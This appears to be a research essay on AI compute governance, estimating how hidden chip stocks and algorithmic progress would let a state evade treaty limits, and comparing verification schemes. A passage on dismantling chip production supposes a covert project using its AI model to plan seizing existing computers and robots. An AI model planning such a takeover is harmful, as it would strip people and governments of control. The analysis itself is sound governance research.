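| Improvement per year (*g*) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 160,000 | 410,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 300,000 | 2.7 million | 24 million |
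| 10 | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 20 | 2 million | 800 million | 320 billion |

Published estimates of *g* cover this whole range. The largest entries are hard to believe, since 320 billion H100e is 16,000 times the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The fastest rates may describe a single year well, but they are a poor guide to the next five years.

### How fast does training become more efficient?

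The standard estimate of algorithmic progress used to be about a threefold gain in efficiency per year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly compute requirements fell. The compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from post-training, in which developers refine the model with feedback and practice tasks.

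Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of benchmark score, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median result was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The method is fragile, since results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. But a direct comparison also points to fast progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. One reader who criticised the method still forecast a 13-fold drop over the following year.

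Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates like Scher's usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A covert project with access to a strong declared model could save compute the same way, but it couldn't distill a model that didn't exist yet.

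Experiments on small models give much lower rates. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyses a public contest to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data alone gave a 12-fold gain over the whole period, and better model design alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han expect some of the design improvements to help large models more, and they didn't test synthetic data or material that companies pay experts to write.

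Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similarly low figure by going through the known innovations. Leaving aside the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, Byrnes thinks the efficiency of the core learning algorithms has improved less than tenfold since 2018. Engineers have also sped up training by using more of each chip's capacity, but this gain is limited because no chip can exceed 100%.

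| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | pretraining compute for a fixed accuracy, 2012–2023 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 (2 to 200) | training compute to match an existing model |
| Ho for Epoch AI, best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | all training compute, including post-training |
| Gundlach | 1.6, or about 2.2 with better data | small models, 2019–2026 |
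| Patel and Han | 1.57 | small models, public data and methods, 2019–2025 |

The ranges for Scher and Ho are 80% intervals. Ho suggests that his answer might vary from day to day. He adds that a rate of 10 implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, which seems too large to him for two models with fairly similar designs.

### Cheaper to run is not the same as cheaper to train

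A figure based on prices sounds faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a finished model, and it falls partly because hardware gets cheaper, which doesn't improve chips that are already hidden. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove this hardware gain leaves a factor of about 9 a year.

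Some of the remainder comes from competition, which leads sellers to cut their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a given benchmark result fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but only about 3-fold after corrections for hardware and competition. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reports that the price per token for a fixed score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These numbers matter to a state that already has a dangerous model, perhaps a stolen one, and wants to run many copies of it, but they don't belong in the formula for training compute.

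### Do small projects gain less?

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain from algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where that gain came from. They tested the main innovations of those years on small models and found a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100-fold.

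Their explanation is that some innovations help more when the developer has more compute. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the type of language model that Transformers replaced. Transformers needed about 6 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend holds up to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the advantage grows to 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data reduces the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from all innovations together might be only 20-fold.

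The conclusion is very uncertain because it extrapolates from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP to training runs about 100,000 times larger. The result also means that *g* depends on which architecture progress is measured against. If developers scale up today's most efficient Transformers without inventing anything, their measured progress is 63% a year compared with LSTMs and zero compared with ordinary Transformers.

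A covert project with even 10,000 hidden H100e would get the full benefit of Transformers from the first day, unlike the small developers who gain little. A single H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds, and 10,000 H100e could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, some 10,000 times the 2023 budgets in the study. The project would miss out only on future methods that need more compute than it has.

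A simple model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how severe that loss could be in an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the available algorithms and *T* is training compute, both in suitable units. Suppose a covert project has *T* = 5. If *A* rises from 3 to 5, the project's capability rises from 15 to 25. If *A* then rises from 5 to 50, its capability stays at 25, while that of a declared developer with *T* = 50 rises from 250 to 2,500.

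The same work offers a different explanation for the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Developers were scaling up, so they may have found methods that favour large scale simply because those were the ones they looked for. If an agreement capped compute, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on small budgets, and these would suit a covert project well.

Gundlach and colleagues note that a project with little compute may also overlook an important method, because the method can look unremarkable in a small test. Caps on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress for everyone. But a covert project can avoid this problem if someone else discovers the method and publishes it.

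### How slow would a covert project be?

*AI 2040* predicts that a covert project would progress very slowly. In the branch of its scenario where China has one, the project has 500,000 H100e, about 0.5% of the roughly 100 million used for declared AI research, which is half the world's total. One author argues that because researchers need compute to test their ideas, the project would take many years to do what the leading companies could do in one.

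A reader calculated that the covert project in this branch would reach superintelligence in about 2044, whereas an unrestrained race would have reached it in 2031, and asked why a year of work should take more than a decade. A rough calculation suggests that it could. A project with 0.5% of the compute would be 14 times slower if research speed grew with the square root of compute, about 6 times slower if it grew with the cube root, and 200 times slower if it were proportional to compute. The scenario's date is within this range, but nobody has measured the relationship well enough to choose between these rules.

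The covert effort's handicap may be smaller. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may be limited by how well they can divide up their work and recombine the results. This limit would waste more of a huge declared effort than of a small covert one.

Critics of the scenario doubt that the project's small share of world compute matters so much. One pointed out that 1.5 million H100e, the median estimate for China's hidden stock, can perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP per second, while a human brain may need only one. The figure for the brain is a guess, and a state with enough compute for a brain would still need to know how to program one. More worryingly, the hidden stock would be about as large as the biggest data center Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which also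 has about 1.5 million H100e. A state with that much hidden compute could probably train anything a leading company can train at its biggest site today.

Published algorithms would help the covert project too. The AI Futures Project wants companies to make all their AI research public, so that every country can see what the others are doing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a July 2026 study of how small developers catch up with the frontier, finds that secrecy among the leaders could slow this catch-up considerably, but that the catch-up continues in the long run as long as some progress is shared. However, small developers in its model also benefit from better hardware, which a covert project relying on a hidden stock of chips would not.

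The scenario assumes that algorithms will spread and that a new paradigm would go straight to any covert project. It therefore calls for declared companies to improve their models mainly by adding compute, which a covert project can't copy. Where companies do improve their algorithms, regulators would steer them towards advances that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks, software designed for particular chips, and methods that work only at great scale.

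This answer is reasonable as long as regulators can tell the two kinds of progress apart. One defender of the plan adds that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale anyway. If that refers to the 88% found by Gundlach and colleagues, it is not very reassuring, because a covert project of this size would already be large enough to benefit from those past gains.

Another critic asked what would stop the covert project from rediscovering methods the agreement forbids. Only the time and compute the research takes would. The protection is therefore weakest for methods researchers already know when the deal begins. One author agrees that timing matters a great deal and would be much more worried about covert projects if the deal came after AI had automated coding.

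By then the project might need few human researchers, and its AI systems could improve themselves. According to Ho, this improvement would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled efficiency. Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho expects a shortage of compute to prevent the most extreme outcomes, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. He was considering leading companies, which would have far more compute for experiments than a covert project.

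### Reaching a danger and overtaking the frontier

Specifying the covert project's goal resolves part of the disagreement. The state might want a particular dangerous capability, such as help designing a biological weapon, or it might want better AI than anyone else has. The same hidden stock of compute may be ample for the first goal but useless for the second.

For a fixed capability, the waiting time depends on the gap between the compute it requires today and the compute available:

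years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log(*g*)

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. A stock of 100,000 H100e in one cluster delivers about an eightieth of that in a year. At *g* = 1.6, the state would have to wait nine years before a one-year run could reach the capability. The wait would be four years at *g* = 3, just under two at 10, and about eighteen months at 20. The catch-up estimates are the most relevant here, provided that someone else reaches the capability first and the covert project can learn from the result.

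To overtake the frontier, however, the project would need to make a major discovery and keep it secret. If both sides use the same algorithms, *g* cancels out and only physical compute matters. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a project with a fixed stock of compute would fall behind by a further factor of 125 in three years. The world's stock grows more slowly in *AI 2040*, but the 1.5 million H100e would still fall from 0.75% of it to less than 0.1% over the same period.

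Hidden compute could matter more if the agreement stopped declared developers from improving their AI. One *AI 2040* author imagines that governments have dismantled the production of advanced chips, and that a covert project with 100,000 chips makes its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040. That gain would require an improvement of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, no faster than the rate found in the small-scale experiments. The author thinks the project could then be only a few years from fully automating AI research. In the paper's main scenario, where declared AI keeps improving, the author doubts that a project of this size would gain much of a strategic advantage.

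A project that stays far behind can still do harm. Better models elsewhere don't make a pathogen designed with an outdated model any less infectious, although they might help other countries detect it or develop a vaccine.

### The stock wears out

Chips in hiding also fail, and the state can't easily replace them. If a share *d* of the stock is lost each year, the formula becomes:

effective compute = initial physical compute × ((1 − *d*) × *g*)ᵗ

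At the loss rate of about 0.45% a year that one American supercomputing center recorded, 98% of the chips would still work after five years. Even a loss of 10% a year would leave 59%. With that 10% loss and *g* at only 1.6, the remaining chips would still provide six times as much effective compute after five years as the full stock did at the start. Effective compute would fall only if algorithms improved by less than 11% a year. Rahman assumes 50% a year even under an agreement, so chip failures alone are unlikely to stop a covert project.

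Old chips may also miss some of the gains. Byrnes gives the example of engineers adapting their training methods to a new chip that works efficiently with less precise numbers. A state with older chips might get little from those methods even if it could read about them. Improvement is therefore probably somewhat slower for a hidden stock than for the world as a whole.

Besides training, the project needs compute for experiments and for running the finished model. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the compute now being built could support hundreds of millions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. For every 100 million agents that the whole world could run, a project with 0.75% of the compute could run 750,000. That would be an enormous team of hackers or researchers by today's standards, but declared developers could run far more agents.

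The compute needed to run a model with a given level of capability falls quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A state that needed only capabilities about a year behind the frontier could therefore run such models on a small part of its hidden compute and keep the rest for training.

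## Where should a treaty set its limits?

A limit on training has to meet two conditions. If a state can exceed it with chips that nobody finds, the limit is unenforceable. If a training run just below it is already dangerous, the limit is useless. A workable limit therefore lies between two quantities:

largest covert run < limit < smallest dangerous run

Suppose a state could keep 100,000 H100e hidden in one cluster for two years. At 40% utilization, they would perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the smallest dangerous run took 10²⁸ FLOP, negotiators could choose any limit between those two numbers. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP, no limit could be both above what the state could hide and below the smallest dangerous run, and the verifier would have to find more of the chips or find them sooner. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a dangerous run needs. If efficiency tripled each year, that requirement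 would fall from 10²⁸ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 months.

Nobody knows how little compute could train a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by MIRI researchers, uses limits on compute as a second-best substitute for limits on what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

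### The limits in four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits: MIRI's draft and three proposals from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last three columns of the table show how long a hidden stock of chips would take to reach the limit set by each ban, if the chips were in one cluster and ran at 40% of their rated speed.

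| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Oversight of training from (FLOP) | Oversight of clusters from | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100e | 3 days | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | none given | 29 days | 3 days | 5 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 100 H100e | 8 years | 10 months | 19 days |
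| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 1,000 H100e | 8 years | 10 months | 19 days |

With any of the estimated amounts of hidden compute, a state could break the two lower bans within a month. Even 5,000 H100e would pass 10²⁴ FLOP within a week. A state with 10,000 hidden H100e would need years to break the bans at 10²⁷ FLOP, but a state with 100,000 would not. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled into China. A state that pooled that many could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks.

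Bans with higher limits do worse on the second condition. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 15 times as large as GPT-5's training run, and it is far from clear that such a run would be harmless.

Limits on cluster size are meant to make unregistered clusters too slow to matter. Sixteen H100s at 40% use would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use. Under Aguirre's proposal, an unregistered cluster of just under 1,000 H100e would need about ten months to reach the level at which training requires a licence. A cluster just below the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need eight years.

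Those two proposals also ban clusters faster than about 10,000 H100e in *A Narrow Path* and about 100,000 H100e in Aguirre's proposal. The largest legal cluster would therefore need eight years to reach the amount of compute at which training is banned under *A Narrow Path*, and ten months under Aguirre's proposal.

MIRI's draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many. Published weights can't be recalled, so the limit tries to stop anyone from improving those models much. It is the easiest limit to break with hidden chips, since 5,000 H100e could reach it in 14 hours.

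### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They looked for this point in each of the verifier's three tasks by asking what happens as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

There is no clear limit below which monitoring declared chips stops working, because inspectors watch each chip individually and a lower limit doesn't make any one chip harder to watch. A lower limit does raise the cost of monitoring, because more people own enough chips to break it. In principle, tracking new chips from the factory also works at any limit.

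As sites get smaller, the search for hidden facilities is the first verification method to fail, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it fails below roughly 10,000 H100e for sites that nobody is trying to hide. For sites that a state actively conceals, that threshold could be as high as 100,000 H100e.

These breaking points are in chips, while most treaty limits are in FLOP. The conversion depends on how long the verifier takes to find a site. In one year, 10,000 H100e can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 can perform about 10²⁷. If the search takes a year, the bans at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP are well below the breaking point even for an unconcealed site, and the bans at 10²⁷ FLOP are at about the breaking point for a well-concealed one.

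The true breaking points could be higher, because Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Since progress on the other two tasks may be easier, they also don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on finding hidden sites.

### How large does a violation have to be to matter?

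MIRI's ban seems to fall far short of the first condition. One member of the team behind it guesses that the verifier would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, and 500,000 H100e could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in an hour and a half.

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP isn't dangerous in itself with today's methods. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level where they expect danger, partly because better algorithms could make smaller runs dangerous, so a state could break such a limit without gaining much. It matters more whether the state's hidden chips are enough for the smallest dangerous run, which may be far above the legal limit.

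A low legal limit is still useful to the verifier. If the law allows no unregistered cluster above 16 H100e, inspectors who find 5,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse can prove a violation without showing what the chips were calculating.

The IAEA has long planned its nuclear inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Inspectors don't expect to notice every smaller loss, but they try to detect a loss of that size before the state could turn the material into a weapon, which for separated plutonium means within about a month.

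According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers identified four parameters that needed numerical values: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 they proposed values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging the results, not as requirements.

An AI agreement could define a significant hidden stock in the same way:

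significant stock = smallest dangerous run ÷ (FLOP per chip per year × detection time in years)

The table gives the result in H100e for chips in one cluster at 40% use.

| Smallest dangerous run | Found within 3 months | Found within 1 year | Found within 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.2 million | 800,000 | 400,000 |

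A verifier that finds sites four times as fast can tolerate hidden stocks four times as large. This makes quick inspections and rewards for informants as valuable as sharper satellite images. But the calculation applies only to training. A state that has stolen a dangerous model can start running it immediately, so even fast detection may come too late.

Negotiators also need to set the required probability of detection. If they wanted a 90% chance of finding 100,000 hidden H100e within a year, the illustrative detection chances for chip accounting, satellites, insiders and spies would give the verifier only a 46% chance.

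### Why the standard is a political choice

Whether 46% is good enough is a political judgment, and no calculation can show the answer. The number of inspections was also a political judgment in the 1963 test ban talks. The two sides discussed inspections because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026).

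Opponents of the ban exploited that uncertainty. They pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and argue that any remaining chance of cheating made the ban unacceptable.

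Daley expects the same dispute over compute limits, because someone can always describe a hidden cluster slightly smaller than the smallest one the verifier can find. More inspections may not settle the dispute, because inspectors who look for forbidden training also learn how a rival's laboratories and military computing work. The rival then restricts access, which creates new doubts and demands for inspection.

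As a remedy, Daley proposes that the two sides test detection methods together before they commit to fixed positions. They would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test and publish the range of uncertainty in the results. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for the test ban, and AI negotiators would have to move much faster.

Daley also considers a weaker agreement, in which states must declare large training runs and allow them to be monitored, but may make them as large as they like. This would give each side some warning of what the other was doing. A run that stayed hidden until the model had been finished and copied would defeat that purpose, even if it was detected later.

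### Few chips, many chips or no new chips

How much a hidden stock of compute matters depends partly on how much compute is legal. MIRI's draft treaty requires every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can reach quickly, for example within 12 hours of an international airport. Owners must report any transfer two weeks in advance. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Companies can keep running existing AI models, but owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't determine.

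Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. This is convincing if the worry is that a covert project will reach a particular capability, but less convincing if the worry is that it will overtake everyone else.

The main weakness of Scher and colleagues' plan is that a government could openly quit the agreement and use its declared chips to race for superintelligence. They acknowledge this and would let the agreement's governing council cap annual chip production. They also count on gathering the chips into known sites to make them easier to disable.

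*AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its deal lets declared compute grow enormously while regulators hold back new algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that this keeps new methods from covert projects and that the extra compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods.

The same post gives a median estimate of about 0.5% of the world's AI compute for a covert Chinese project. This matches the other published median, 1.5 million H100e, if the world has 300 million H100e when the deal begins, a total it would reach around the middle of 2029 at the scenario's growth rate. If the declared stock then grew a hundredfold, the hidden share would shrink to 0.005%, and the covert project would have little chance of overtaking everyone else.

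However, a large declared stock makes misuse harder to rule out. With 200 million declared H100e, a verifier has to account for 99.95% of their work to be sure that nobody is secretly using 100,000 of them. If the declared stock were 100 times larger, that share would rise to 99.9995%.

### The "dry tinder" objection

A more serious objection concerns what would happen to all those chips if the deal collapsed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the chips to flammable structures that a city builds while it holds back a fire. The deal would pause software progress just before AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, but the world's compute would still grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

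The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes this self-improvement about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that a process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A state that broke the deal could also immediately use banned algorithms, since companies would have published them.

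In the scenario, the United States and China would enforce their deal through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centers. Each side's chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other.

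For this threat to work, the verifier would have to detect a violation within days or even hours, far shorter than any detection time in the table. The victim would also have to be willing to retaliate. Forethought considers this the biggest problem, because both sides would lose their data centers, and probably their chip factories and robots. A government might hesitate for a few days, which could be long enough for the other side to win.

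*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that a collapse could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown. It cites a co-author's estimate that a slowdown has a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The post's author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or forces the other side to abandon it, at about 20%. These are personal judgments, but if they are roughly right, a treaty shouldn't accept a much more dangerous collapse to make covert projects less important.

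Under the plan, each side would also keep an agreed reserve of chips that would survive a collapse of the deal. The reserves would follow the balance of power before the deal, which Forethought gives as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Hidden chips would matter much more after a collapse. If the reserves totaled 10 million H100e, China's share would be 800,000, and a hidden stock of 1.5 million would almost triple its remaining compute.

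Forethought tentatively prefers a treaty that stops countries from adding chips and lets software improve slowly. The disadvantage is that better software would leak to covert projects. But governments could add chips later if this approach turned out badly, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become a large part of the economy. *Additional research for Plan A* also says that a version of the plan that mainly limits compute is easier to enforce than the original.

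This argument for starting with few chips is persuasive, even though a hidden stock would then be a larger share of the total. If the world froze its stock at about 50 million H100e, roughly where recent growth would put it at the end of 2026, 100,000 hidden H100e would equal 0.2% of that stock. That is still far too little to overtake the declared developers by compute alone, if those developers can keep improving their AI.

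### Dismantling chip production

Governments could go further and destroy existing chips along with the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, which would give other governments plenty of time to react to an open violation. Scher and colleagues decided against proposing this because people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

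After dismantling, any surviving hidden stock would have no legal competition, which is a drawback for verification. A cluster of 100,000 H100e, or 0.05% of the world's compute at the start of 2029 in *AI 2040*, could then be the largest on Earth. One of the scenario's authors therefore worries more about a project of this size after dismantling than under the deal.

A critic of the scenario can reasonably reply that in a world without large data centers or a robot industry, a covert project would have little to take over once it had a better model. It would have to build factories, robots and more chips, and others would probably notice. In the world of *AI 2040*, the project could use its model to plan how to seize existing computers and robots.

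The verifier's standard would have to be stricter after dismantling, because a hidden cluster could stay useful for years while nobody else made progress. A stock would count as significant if it could become dangerous at any point during the agreement. In ten years, a covert project could perform 10²⁷ FLOP with only 8,000 H100e, even without better algorithms.

### Safety margins and falling limits

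A safety margin protects against mistakes about where danger begins and against unexpected progress. Suppose negotiators decided that GPT-5's training run, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was safe with the methods of 2025. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would leave a 66-fold margin. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit would match GPT-5 after nearly four years.

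Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the Transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would shorten the four years to two. A ban at 10²⁵ has a margin of only 6.6, so one such jump would use it up. A ban at 10²⁷ is already above GPT-5's training compute, so by this measure it has no margin.

These margins apply to states that obey the limit. For a state that cheats, the important margin is between the significant stock and what the verifier can find, and it shrinks at the same rate. The next table assumes that the smallest dangerous run takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and that the verifier has a year to find the chips.

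| Gain in efficiency per year | Significant stock today | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | 80,000 H100e | 50,000 | 20,000 | 7,600 |
| 3-fold | 80,000 H100e | 27,000 | 3,000 | 330 |
| 10-fold | 80,000 H100e | 8,000 | 80 | 1 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the significant stock falls below 10,000 H100e, the breaking point for unconcealed sites, in just under two years. If efficiency rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, this takes more than four years. Slowing algorithmic progress would therefore give the verifier more time than modestly better satellites could.

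MIRI's draft bans research that would make AI more capable or more efficient, because Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think nobody should. Limits on chips alone wouldn't slow the research enough. The MIRI team member who guessed the size of the hidden stock points to early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s.

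If research keeps making AI training more efficient, a treaty has to lower its compute limits over time. With threefold gains each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall to 10²⁴ after about two years to keep the same margin. States have accepted limits below what they already had before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each.

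Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. A government that benefits from the old limit could therefore block every reduction. If the treaty instead included a schedule of reductions, the limits would fall each year unless both governments agreed to keep them.

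Negotiators can't know in advance how quickly to lower the limits, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. MIRI's draft includes a way to adjust the schedule. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors could test the resulting models. If models trained with the same compute became more capable every year, the inspectors would know that research was continuing despite the ban, and roughly how fast the limits had to fall.

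The limit on cluster size is harder to lower. Scher and colleagues suggest it might have to drop from 16 H100e to 8, although they expect trouble finding clusters below 100 H100e. A lower limit would let inspectors act against smaller clusters they found, but it wouldn't help them find any.
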